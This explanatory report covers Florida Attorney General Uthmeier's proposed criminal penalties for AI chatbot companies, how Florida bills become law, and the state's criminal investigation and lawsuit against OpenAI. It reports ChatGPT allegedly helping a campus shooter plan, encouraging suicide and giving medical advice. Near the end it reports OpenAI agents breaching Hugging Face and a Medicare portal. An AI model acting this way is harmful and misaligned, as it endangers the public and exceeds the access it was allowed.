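# Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's proposal for criminal penalties on AI chatbot companies, and its progress in the Legislature

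## How an attorney general's proposal becomes law in Florida

On 8 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI chatbots contribute to crimes. No one had drafted the text when he announced the proposal, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, the proposal is not law, and the Legislature cannot pass it before 2 March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

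Under Uthmeier's proposal, a company that owns, controls or distributes a chatbot could face prosecution when the chatbot takes part in a crime. A conviction could bring fines, payments to victims, an outside monitor or a suspension of business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Uthmeier can prosecute and sue under existing Florida law, but for a new law he needs a legislator to file the bill, a majority vote in each chamber, and a governor who does not veto it (or enough votes to override the veto).

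### Uthmeier and his office

Uthmeier, a Republican lawyer, was Governor Ron DeSantis's chief of staff from October 2021 to February 2025. DeSantis appointed him attorney general when Ashley Moody left for the U.S. Senate, and he took office on 17 February 2025. He had never been elected to the office when he made the proposal in September, eight weeks before the election. A candidate risks very little by announcing a proposal without a text, though the timing doesn't make this one insincere.

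Uthmeier won that election on 3 November 2026 by 50.92 percent to 49.08 percent, or about 151,000 votes out of 8.2 million. His opponent was José Javier Rodríguez, a Democrat who had been a state senator and an assistant U.S. secretary of labor. Rodríguez had promised to investigate Uthmeier's part in the scandal over Hope Florida, a state welfare initiative. A grand jury had placed Uthmeier at the center of that scandal (Payne, 2026, *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal*). The win gives him a four-year term (Brutus and Staletovich, 2026, *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory*). That term is long enough for four regular sessions of the Legislature, so the proposal could return if it fails in 2027.

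Florida's attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, a member of the state Cabinet and the head of the Department of Legal Affairs. The elected state attorneys of Florida's twenty judicial circuits prosecute most criminal cases. The attorney general's smaller Office of Statewide Prosecution handles a statutory list of offenses when they cross circuit lines. In April 2026 that office opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and on 1 June the state filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* mentions both actions. Neither required a vote of the Legislature, but creating a new crime does. If Uthmeier wants his own prosecutors to bring the cases, the bill will probably also have to add the new offense to their list.

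Uthmeier has no seat in either chamber, and only legislators can file bills. An attorney general who wants a law must ask a legislator to file it, much like a trade association or a parent, though legislators are much more likely to respond to him. The flow chart in the Florida Senate's *How an Idea Becomes a Law* begins with a legislator, a citizen or a group suggesting legislation, and then a senator decides whether to introduce it. Uthmeier told reporters on 8 September that he had spoken with several interested lawmakers, but the CBS News account of his remarks does not name them.

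### From filing to signature

The legislator who files a bill is its sponsor, but need not have written it. The Senate's drafting service either writes the text or checks the style of a draft written elsewhere, so Uthmeier's lawyers could write every word of a bill that a senator then sponsors. The sponsor files the bill with the secretary of the Senate, and it gets a number. An ordinary bill needs only one member willing to file it. Committees can also originate bills, with the leadership's approval. According to the Florida Senate's glossary, a committee chair may propose a subject "of broad committee significance" if the Senate President agrees beforehand, and the draft becomes a bill once the committee has voted for it and filed it.

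The presiding officer (the President in the Senate, the Speaker in the House) then refers the bill to one or more committees based on its subject. According to the Florida Senate's outline of the process, each committee studies the bill and decides whether to amend, pass or reject it. A committee can also take no action before the session ends, and many bills die that way. One example is the Florida Senate's *SB 1344* (2026), which would have required age checks for companion chatbots (those built to maintain a personal or emotional relationship with the user). The last entry in its history is "Died in Commerce and Tourism", dated 13 March 2026, the sixtieth day of that year's session.

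A bill that gets through its committees goes to the full chamber. The chamber reads it on three separate days, usually by title only, unless members vote to waive the three-day rule. Passage takes a majority of those voting. The bill then starts over in the other chamber, with committees and a floor vote. Sponsors commonly arrange for a matching bill there from the start so that both chambers can work at once.

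Both chambers must pass the same text. If the second chamber amends the bill, the first can accept or refuse the changes, and the bill can go back and forth several times. If they still disagree, they can appoint a conference committee. A majority of each chamber's delegates must agree on the committee's report, which each chamber must then adopt as a whole. In a criminal bill, the disputed words may well be the ones that define the crime.

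The bill goes last to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or do nothing. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Florida Constitution*, a bill becomes law if the governor does not veto it within seven consecutive days of receiving it. If the Legislature has already adjourned for the year, the governor has 15 days, according to a 2012 chart from the clerk of the Florida House of Representatives. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, though after adjournment they must wait for their next session to try. Any bill passed in the 2027 regular session will go to Byron Donalds, whom voters elected in November 2026 to succeed DeSantis as governor.

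Florida legislators filed 3,578 bills in 2020 and passed only 210, or about 6 percent, according to Florida Chamber of Commerce figures cited by the Miami Herald. That rate somewhat understates the odds, because matching bills in the two chambers count twice among the filings and at most once among the laws. It also groups freshman legislators' pet projects with a Speaker's priorities. Still, an idea with no text and no named sponsor is much further from becoming law than a filed bill.

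### The 2027 calendar

In odd-numbered years the regular session opens on the first Tuesday after the first Monday in March, which in 2027 is 2 March. It can last sixty consecutive days, to 30 April, and extending it requires a three-fifths vote of each chamber. A bill that has not passed by the end of the session dies, and its sponsor has to file it again for the next one.

The newly elected Legislature has met once, on 17 November 2026, for the organization session that the constitution (in Counsel Stack's copy) sets for the fourteenth day after each general election. Legislators meet that day only to organize and choose officers, so they could not have passed the September proposal even if a bill had been ready. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that the new House Speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members at the session to treat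 the dangers of AI as urgent.

Legislators must file bills by about the time the session opens. For the 2026 session, which began on 13 January, Florida House members had to have bills in final draft form by 7 January and approved for filing by 9 January, the Friday before opening day, according to a House memo. On the same schedule, the 2027 deadlines would be 24 and 26 February, though the new House may choose other dates. That would give a House sponsor about twelve weeks from 5 December 2026. The Senate has usually accepted bills until noon on opening day. Missing the deadline would make passage harder, but a legislator could still offer the language as an amendment to another bill on the same subject.

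A special session, a short sitting held outside the regular session to consider stated subjects, could move this process forward. The governor can call one by issuing a proclamation that states its purpose, and legislators may generally consider only business within that purpose, according to Ballotpedia's *Article III, Florida Constitution*. DeSantis called legislators back in late April 2026 for a special session to redraw political districts, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida Senate bill requires candidate stock disclosures, clears path for redistricting* (2026).

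The Legislature can also call itself into special session. Under *Fla. Stat. 11.011*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the Senate President and the House Speaker can do this by joint proclamation. Alternatively, 20 percent of the members, or 32 of the 160, can certify in writing that conditions warrant a session. The Department of State then polls all members, and three-fifths must agree. An attorney general can ask for a session but has no other role in these procedures.

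### What it means to convict a company

If a drunk driver runs a red light and wrecks a parked car, the car's owner can sue for the price of the car. To win that civil case, the owner must show that the claim is more likely true than not. The state can also prosecute the driver, but it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, because a conviction can send the driver to jail and leaves the driver with a criminal record.

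Florida's June suit against OpenAI is civil, and most plans for regulating chatbots also rely on civil enforcement. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026), a bill on companion chatbots, classed violations as unfair or deceptive business practices. The attorney general would enforce it by suing, but only after giving the operator 30 days to fix the problem. The September proposal would allow criminal prosecution separately from civil suits, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

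Under a general rule called corporate criminal liability, a company itself, and not only its staff, can be convicted and punished for a crime. Courts treat the acts and intentions of a company's employees as its own. Suppose a trucking firm's dispatcher orders drivers to falsify their rest logs so that loads arrive sooner. Because the dispatcher is doing his job and the firm profits, a prosecutor may be able to charge the dispatcher, the firm or both. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for federal crimes in 1909, in a case about a railroad whose staff had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. States differ on the details, including how senior the guilty employee has to be. Uthmeier conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars", so the punishment falls on the company's money and its freedom to operate. One of the penalties he has in mind is monitorship, a court order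 that places a convicted company under an outside supervisor for a time.

In the trucking example, a person committed the act. A chatbot is not an employee, and it is far from clear whose act its answer is. This may be why Florida's investigators are so interested in the people around the chatbot. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists the records they demanded from OpenAI, which include an organizational chart and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, for each of three dates in 2024 and 2025. With records like these, a prosecutor can start to work out who was in a position to know what, and when.

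The other old doctrine that matters here is aiding and abetting, which means helping or encouraging another person's crime in a way that the law punishes as taking part in it. A man drives his friend to a liquor store and keeps the engine running while the friend robs it. If he knew the plan and meant to help, Florida law treats him as a principal in the robbery, and he faces the same punishment as the robber even though he stayed in the car. A taxi driver who gives the robber the same ride without knowing about the plan has committed no crime, even though the ride helped the robber just as much.

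The two drivers differ only in mens rea, or mental state, which is what a prosecutor must prove the accused knew, intended or disregarded. It can determine whether a killing is murder, a lesser crime or no crime at all. If a motorist kills a cyclist, it matters whether he aimed at the cyclist, was racing through a school zone without caring who was there, or was driving carefully and lost sight of the road in the sun.

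The mental state that a bill required prosecutors to prove could settle most cases against chatbot companies in advance. If they had to show that someone at the company intended the particular crime, they would hardly ever succeed, but if they only had to show that the company knew its chatbot sometimes helps criminals, every large developer might be exposed. The Capitolist reported that Uthmeier's office did not specify on 8 September what level of knowledge, intent or involvement it would have to prove. Uthmeier asked that day how aware executives had been of the crimes and how involved they were, which suggests that he has senior executives in mind. But he was talking about what his office was looking into, and a sponsor could write a stricter or looser test into the bill.

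## What Uthmeier proposed in September 2026

Uthmeier announced the September proposal in Tampa with Mark Glass, who heads the Florida Department of Law Enforcement. The Florida Channel's *9/8/26 Attorney General’s Press Conference on Proposed Legislation of Criminal Sanctions* (2026) is a recording of the announcement, and the fullest written account is FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) summarizes his office's press release and quotes a statement from Uthmeier.

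No one had written a bill, so the proposal's terms come from statements by Uthmeier and his office and from reporters' paraphrases. The paraphrases differ in small ways that would matter a great deal in a statute. News stories shouldn't be read as closely as draft laws, but these differences are a fair guide to what a drafter will have to decide.

### Which companies

The proposal would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes a chatbot, a much larger group than the few laboratories that build them. OpenAI does all three with ChatGPT. A bank that puts a licensed chatbot on its website arguably distributes it too, as does an app store that offers one for download, though neither trained the chatbot.

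Uthmeier's office also used a test of practical control, meaning real power over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. The word "practical" suggests that prosecutors would look at who can change the system, whatever the contracts say. If a technology group keeps its model in one subsidiary and sells the app through another, but staff at the parent company decide which questions the chatbot refuses, the parent has practical control. The bank also has some if it can choose the chatbot's topics or switch off a filter.

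It isn't clear how the practical control test fits with the longer list of owners, controllers and distributors. The Capitolist includes companies with practical control among the businesses that could be liable, so an app store could still face charges as a distributor. CBS News reported that the proposal would target companies with practical control. A drafter could take that as a limit, in which case the app store probably wouldn't face charges.

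News reports also differ on what a company must control to be liable. The Capitolist listed design, training, deployment "or" safety settings, while CBS News wrote "and". The difference matters most for developers that publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Such a developer controlled the training but doesn't control the safety settings on other people's computers. It could be liable for copies it can't monitor or switch off if control over any one item is enough, but it would have a good defense if the bill requires control over all four.

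State AG Report added that the companies covered also "profit from" the system, and that control includes making it available to users in Florida. A profit requirement might exempt a university that gives its model away. The reference to Florida users would help prosecutors tie the offense to the state when the company is based in California.

Uthmeier said the proposal could also extend to social media companies that use AI in ways that result in criminal conduct, according to FOX 13 News. A platform with its own chatbot would presumably fall under the proposal already, so he may have had other uses of AI in mind, such as the software that decides which posts people see. No account of his remarks specifies which uses he meant.

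### What the chatbot would have to do

Most accounts say the proposal applies when a chatbot "participates" in a crime. CBS News also used the phrase "aid or abet", and Green wrote in *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* of chatbots that "facilitate or commit" crimes. Uthmeier himself spoke of penalties for companies "when their chatbots break the law".

Some of these terms cover much more conduct than others. Facilitating a crime could mean only making it easier, which a map or a bus timetable can do. Aiding and abetting normally requires that the helper knew of the crime and meant to help. Uthmeier's main example was the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. He said the shooter had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus. A librarian who told a stranger when the student union was busiest would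 have made the attack easier without committing any crime. But according to Mitch Perry of the news network States Newsroom, the chat logs also include a question about how many victims it takes to get media attention. If the stranger had also asked the librarian that, a jury might judge her answer differently.

A drafter therefore has to decide whether to judge a chatbot's answer alone or together with everything the user has typed. Uthmeier seems to favor judging the whole conversation. He called the exchanges in the Florida State case extensive and specific, and he said the proposal would focus on the actions and words of AI systems.

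That focus recalls Uthmeier's remark in April, when his office announced its criminal investigation of OpenAI, that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person. The September proposal could be written to turn this remark into a rule. A prosecutor would determine what crime a person would have committed by saying what the chatbot said, then charge the company with that crime. Nobody in Uthmeier's office is on record as describing the proposal this way, and the rule would still need a substitute for the person's mental state. But it would explain why he talks about chatbots breaking the law when he concedes in his statement that no one can charge a chatbot.

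The proposal would also differ from the state's civil suit. That suit, described in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, largely alleges that OpenAI hid serious risks from the public. Under the September proposal, a company could face charges for what its chatbot told one user, even if the company had been completely honest about the chatbot's failings.

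Uthmeier also complained that the questions in the Florida State case should, at the very least, have raised a red flag so that officers could make their own threat assessment. The terms that CBS News, The Capitolist and State AG Report described include no duty to alert the police. Such a duty would make for a quite different law, because the offense would be failing to report. It would also need a threshold for reporting, since hunters and crime novelists ask about ammunition too, and a company that feared prosecution would have good reason to report them. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* raised the related problem of how companies would separate lawful users from unlawful ones while protecting privacy and free speech.

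### The penalties

Accounts of the proposal agree on fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitorship, but differ on suspending a company's business in Florida. FOX 13 News reported suspension as a penalty for some cases and Perry described it as a possibility, while The Capitolist and State AG Report left it out of their lists. Uthmeier may have been more definite about the other penalties, or the two outlets may have omitted suspension for brevity.

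All of these penalties would come after a conviction. FOX 13 News tied suspension to a conviction, and State AG Report did the same for the other penalties. FOX 35 Orlando wrote that companies could face penalties if prosecutors determined that their platforms took part in a crime, but that wording is probably imprecise, since prosecutors can't sentence anyone.

None of these accounts gives the size of a fine, the length of a suspension or the grade of the offense. Florida's general sentencing law sets the maximum fine for most felonies between $5,000 and $15,000, which is very little for a large AI company. A judge can impose a higher fine, up to double the offender's gain or double the victim's financial loss. But that may not raise the fine much, because a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year and much of a family's loss in a shooting is not financial. If Uthmeier wants heavy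 fines, the bill will probably have to set its own amounts.

Monitorship might worry a company more than a fine would, because an outside supervisor could read internal safety tests, question engineers and report to a judge. Uthmeier has not explained whether the supervisor could also order changes to the chatbot. Such changes could affect users well beyond Florida, since a company usually offers much the same model everywhere and might not want to maintain a separate version for one state.

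Suspension is the most severe of the four. The company would presumably have to block its Florida users, including schools, hospitals and small businesses that had done nothing wrong. A judge might well hesitate to order that over one crime. The threat could still help prosecutors, because even a small chance of losing the whole Florida market would give a company a strong reason to settle.

### Medical advice

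Uthmeier had a separate plan for chatbots that give medical advice. He argued that chatbots are not licensed doctors and are not always accurate, yet can seem like a credible person. According to FOX 13 News, he said his office had identified people who were harmed by following a chatbot's recommendations. The account does not include the number of cases, the products involved or the injuries.

Reports differ on what Uthmeier wants to do about chatbots' medical advice. FOX 13 News reported that his office was already working with the Florida Board of Medicine, which licenses and disciplines the state's physicians, to investigate potentially unlawful advice. According to Perry, he was going to call on the board to investigate. CBS News reported that he would work with the board on rules for chatbots and their unlicensed practice of medicine, and that his plan also included liability for medical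 advice.

Practicing medicine without a license is already a felony in Florida, so the state can investigate without waiting for the Legislature. The board can also adopt rules, but only within the powers legislators have given it, which mainly concern physicians. It could not create a new crime for software companies. Some action on medical advice could therefore come before the March session, even if the rest of the proposal has to wait.

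The hard part will be deciding when a chatbot is practicing medicine. A medical encyclopedia doesn't need a license to list the usual dose of a drug. A chatbot can provide the same information, but it can also ask about symptoms, suggest a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, which is much closer to what a doctor does. A rule that covered every health question would take away a source of information that many people use when they can't see a doctor. Limiting the rule to chatbots that claim to be doctors, however, would miss much of what Uthmeier complained about, because people can rely on a chatbot's advice without thinking it has a license.

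### The police commissioner's concerns

Glass spoke mostly about people who use AI to commit crimes. He called child sexual abuse material damaging "even when fabricated" and said AI-generated images can delay investigations. One likely reason is that officers may spend time looking for a child who does not exist. CBS News reported that he thought legislation might be needed. DeSantis had already signed HB 1159 in March, which made creating such images a second-degree felony.

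FOX 13 News also reported that investigators are seeing criminals, including some with little or no experience, use AI to clone voices and write viruses and other malware. Uthmeier mentioned scam calls made from correctional facilities. According to FOX 35 Orlando, he wants to hold AI companies accountable when scammers use their products.

These examples fit the proposal unevenly. When a system generates an illegal image, the output is contraband, so it is fairly easy to argue that the system took part in the crime. That argument is harder to make about a cloned voice, because the same tool can read an audiobook or speak for someone who has lost their voice to illness, and it may have no way to detect that a call is a scam. The tool also may not be a chatbot, so a bill that covered only chatbots could fail to cover it.

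CBS News also listed cases in which chatbots encouraged users to take their own lives. Suicide is not a crime in Florida, but deliberately assisting one is manslaughter, so a prosecutor might be able to use that existing offense. The prosecutor would have to show that a chatbot's encouragement counts as assistance.

The remaining speaker FOX 13 News named was Melissa Sims, a registered nurse consultant. Police arrested her in January 2025 after investigators relied on a screenshot of a text message that she says was fake. She spent months fighting the case before it was dismissed, and she said no one had checked the original. Her complaint is serious, but it is mainly about how police and prosecutors handle evidence. A law punishing AI companies would not have made anyone check the screenshot. She asked for accountability "from investigation to courtroom", which would require a different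 bill.

### Why he wants the law

In Tampa, Uthmeier gave his main reason for holding AI companies criminally liable: "They design, they control, and they significantly profit from these AI chatbots." Many companies, including carmakers and gun manufacturers, design and profit from products that criminals use, and the state does not usually prosecute them for it. The statement that MLex quoted addresses this objection by saying that AI is not a "silent tool", because it "picks the hour, chooses the place, and walks someone through the plan".

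Uthmeier's argument has some merit, because a gun can't answer follow-up questions and a company can train a chatbot to refuse a request. But his wording goes further than his account of the Florida State case, in which he described a man asking about times and places. The outcome of a trial could depend on whether ChatGPT's replies only answered a question about the busiest hour or picked the hour for an attack.

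In remarks that Green quoted, he also said that technology companies had enjoyed a "hall pass" for 15 years while addictive features took away much of children's youth. He seems to think that lawmakers waited too long to act on social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake, and he warned that it would be too late if Florida did not act on AI now. This argument supports passing some law soon more than it supports criminal penalties, since a civil law could come just as quickly.

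"This is not a ban on AI," Uthmeier said, adding that he wants tools that help people, including the police, "to go out and catch bad guys". It is fair to say that the proposal as a whole is not a ban. The closest it comes is suspension, which would apply only to a convicted company and only in Florida.

### Drafts since September

Uthmeier's proposal had no text for a legislator to file, and he said the work was at an early stage. According to The Florida Channel's *9/8/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026), his office would work with lawmakers to draft legislation before the next session. Some early coverage made the proposal sound further along, and Green called it "the bill".

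As of 5 December 2026, a search of news coverage from 1 October onward had found no draft, revised version or restatement from his office. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because drafting is mostly private and Florida generally keeps legislators' draft bills confidential until they are filed. The September statements remain the latest known version, and they leave open what "participated" means, what a prosecutor would have to prove about the company's knowledge or intent, and how the new offense would fit with existing state and federal law.

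## The criminal investigation and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Uthmeier began pursuing OpenAI under existing law five months before he proposed a new one. On 9 April 2026 he announced on X that his office was investigating the company and demanded answers about activities that had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting", according to *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026). Later that month, after prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, the Office of Statewide Prosecution opened a criminal investigation. The state sued OpenAI in civil court on 1 June. The two cases share many facts but have different standards of proof and could end very differently.

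### The shooting and the chat logs

The attack on 17 April 2025 at Florida State University's Tallahassee campus killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, was a 20-year-old student there.

The attack injured six people, five of them by gunfire, and reports differ on whether the number wounded was five or six because some leave out the person who was not shot. In the Tallahassee Police Department's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), issued the day of the attack, the chief counted five surviving victims with gunshot injuries and another person who was hurt trying to run away. Police gave the same breakdown the next day, according to CBS News' *FSU mass shooting kills 2 people, injures 6; suspect in custody*. Mitch Perry of States Newsroom wrote that six people were shot, which is one too many.

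Besides his questions about the campus and media attention, Ikner asked ChatGPT how Florida punishes school shooters, according to Perry. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the civil suit, alleges that he also got instructions for his handgun and, less than a day before the attack, asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university.

The state's prosecutors have reviewed the logs, but its civil lawyers took several of their quotations from a federal lawsuit that a victim's widow filed in May. The quotations are short, and a jury would need to see the full replies. In one, ChatGPT mentions Friday evenings in reply to a question about when the student union was busiest, though the attack took place on a Thursday. The rest of the reply may have covered other days. The extract alone is weak support for Uthmeier's claim that AI "picks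 the hour".

### The criminal investigation

According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's April announcement, prosecutors ordered OpenAI to hand over all its policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. They also wanted its policies on cooperating with the police, including when to report possible past, present or future crimes. The subpoena covered 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 and required OpenAI to give the date of every change. Prosecutors also asked for its public statements about the shooting and the staff lists described earlier, including one for the day of the attack.

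With these records, a prosecutor could compare what OpenAI's rules required with what its staff did. If the rules told reviewers to call the police about a threat to a campus, and a reviewer read Ikner's conversations and closed the file, the prosecutor could identify a particular person who knew something and did nothing. But if nobody at OpenAI saw the conversations before the attack, which is quite possible with a service this large, the records would mostly show a gap in its safeguards, and it would be much harder to build a murder case on that.

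A stricter policy adopted after the shooting could suggest that OpenAI thought the old one was inadequate, but companies often tighten their rules after a disaster whether or not they were at fault.

The legal theory in the announcement is aiding and abetting, which in Florida covers anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a person in committing a crime. "Counsels" probably best describes what ChatGPT is accused of, since it supplied only words. Prosecutors would also have to attribute its replies to OpenAI. Uthmeier said in April that the investigation would determine whether the company bears criminal responsibility for "ChatGPT's actions". No court has ruled on that question.

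Uthmeier's office widened the investigation the same month to cover the killings of two University of South Florida doctoral students, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon. Perry reported that the office did so after learning that the primary suspect had used ChatGPT. The state alleges in its complaint that the killings were "plotted using ChatGPT", but the topics it lists mostly concern hiding evidence.

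The timing of those questions matters, but the complaint's passage on the case doesn't date them. Before a killing, questions about hiding evidence can reveal a plan, and someone who knowingly helps with the plan may be a party to the murder. Someone who helps only afterward is usually an accessory after the fact, a separate and lesser offense in Florida. The South Florida case could therefore be a weaker basis for a murder charge against OpenAI than the Florida State case, even though the suspect's questions sound at least as incriminating.

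By 8 September, when he announced his proposal, Uthmeier was asking about OpenAI's executives. "What designs? What intentionality was there?" he said in Tampa. Emails, design documents and safety test results might answer those questions more fully than policies and organizational charts can, so further subpoenas would be an obvious next step. As of 5 December 2026, a search had found no confirmation that his office announced any in September.

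A search of news coverage also found no report of a charge against OpenAI, Altman or any employee by that date. Uthmeier said on 1 June that the investigation was continuing, and his September remarks suggest it still was. Eight months is not long for a criminal investigation of a large company, so the lack of charges is weak evidence about the strength of the case.

OpenAI has said that it wasn't responsible for the Florida State shooting and that it is cooperating with investigators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In an April statement that Perry quoted, the company promised to keep prioritizing safety "while balancing privacy and other civil liberties". Privacy is a real difficulty because, to catch more users like Ikner, OpenAI would probably have to examine many more conversations of people who aren't planning violence.

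### The lawsuit of 1 June

The state filed its civil suit in the circuit court of Highlands County, in central Florida. The defendants are five OpenAI entities and Altman, whom the state wants to hold personally liable. The 83-page complaint seeks a jury trial, according to *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026).

Several of the ten counts allege violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection law. The state says OpenAI's advertising doesn't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It cites a campaign that showed the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". As examples of ChatGPT's mistakes, it points to invented cases that lawyers relied on and were fined for by courts.

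The state also accuses OpenAI of collecting personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Other counts allege negligence, a defective design, a failure to warn users and fraud about teenagers' safety. The last count is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a state sue over harm to the community. In the complaint, the state's lawyers cite the shooting as an example of the danger and write that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killings. They can use that phrase without proving a crime because none of the state's requests in this civil suit depends on a conviction.

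Much of the evidence in the complaint comes from news stories, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. This is normal at the start of a case, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The state cites a finding that about 45 percent of chatbots' answers to questions about world events contained errors. That figure covers several chatbots, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT is wrong. In an MIT Media Lab study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier at the end. Chatbot use may cause loneliness, but the link could also exist because lonely people use chatbots more.

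The design claim has a similar weakness. The state argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about violence or self-harm. In the Florida State extracts, ChatGPT mostly answered questions, though the state says it also volunteered some information. OpenAI could reply that a user who asks about violence should expect an answer. But that reply would be much less persuasive to a jury if the user was a child in obvious distress, as in some of the other cases the state cites.

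The state's allegations against Altman are more specific. It says he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. Proving this would partly answer the question about executives that Uthmeier raised in September, but it would not show that Altman knew about a particular user's plan to kill.

OpenAI responded to the suit in a statement to NPR, which Waagmeester quoted. The company said it had built safeguards for minors into its products, including a tool that predicts users' ages and a more protective setting for anyone whose age is uncertain. The state says the free version has no age verification. Both claims could be true, since predicting an age is not the same as verifying it, and the dispute may depend on whether a prediction is good enough.

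### Three months in federal court

OpenAI's first known move in court was to take the suit to federal court in Fort Pierce. It argued that the claims belonged there because the state had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. On 10 July the state asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state said it was suing only under Florida law and had mentioned the federal act to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair.

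The state's lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). They had prepared for the dispute by expressly disclaiming any federal claim in the complaint.

Florida won the dispute over which court should hear its suit. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), dated 10 September, reported that the judge found the federal court had no jurisdiction and that complete preemption did not apply. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject, and it is "complete" in the rare cases where federal law takes over a subject so fully that a state claim counts as a federal one. The ruling did not decide the merits of the case, so OpenAI can still argue in Highlands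 County that federal law overrides the claim about children's data.

### The request to halt new models

On 28 September, less than three weeks after that report, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI before any trial. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. It also wants limits on ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language, and on techniques that prolong conversations.

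The request to halt development goes well beyond the specific orders the state sought in June, which concerned children's data and OpenAI's claims about safety. To support it, the state cites incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The incidents include breaches of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and of an Australian Medicare statistics portal, as well as attempted hacks of U.S. government websites. Some happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026).

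These serious failures support the state's argument that OpenAI overstates how safe its systems are. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI deceived or injured consumers in Florida, the focus of a consumer protection suit. A judge might therefore grant an order on children's data or advertising but refuse one on new models. An order on new models would also restrict work done mostly in California, and OpenAI would almost certainly appeal it.

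The state answers the objection that it is asking for too much by arguing that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In a video, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. But a company can consistently want limits on every AI developer and oppose limits on itself alone. If OpenAI stopped and its competitors didn't, it would lose business, and the public might not be much safer.

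As of 5 December 2026, a search had found no ruling on the injunction and no court filing from OpenAI answering the request. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the case as "under deliberation" and had no entries after 28 September. The Highlands County case number is 26000295GCAXMX.

In a separate case, a widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting has told a federal court that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI could make a free speech argument against Florida too, especially against an order about which words ChatGPT may use.

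### What existing law can give the state

A conviction under existing law would give Uthmeier a public finding that OpenAI committed a crime, but probably not much money, because Florida's usual felony fines are low. A criminal case could also send an executive or another employee to prison, which a civil suit cannot do, but prosecutors would need to prove what that person knew and intended.

The civil suit could bring in far more. The consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children and imposed the maximum, the penalty would be $200 million. That is about three days of revenue for ChatGPT, which Waagmeester reported was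 earning $2 billion a month. A court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking damages.

A civil court can also order changes to the product. Uthmeier said in June that OpenAI should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. A settlement could add an outside monitor, so the state might get much of what the September proposal offers without convicting anyone. The privacy advocacy group EPIC welcomed the suit on similar grounds in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, writing that "no law has an AI exemption".

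Both cases also put pressure on OpenAI before any verdict. Bloomberg Law reported that the company was preparing to file for an initial public offering when Florida sued, and an open criminal investigation could worry investors.

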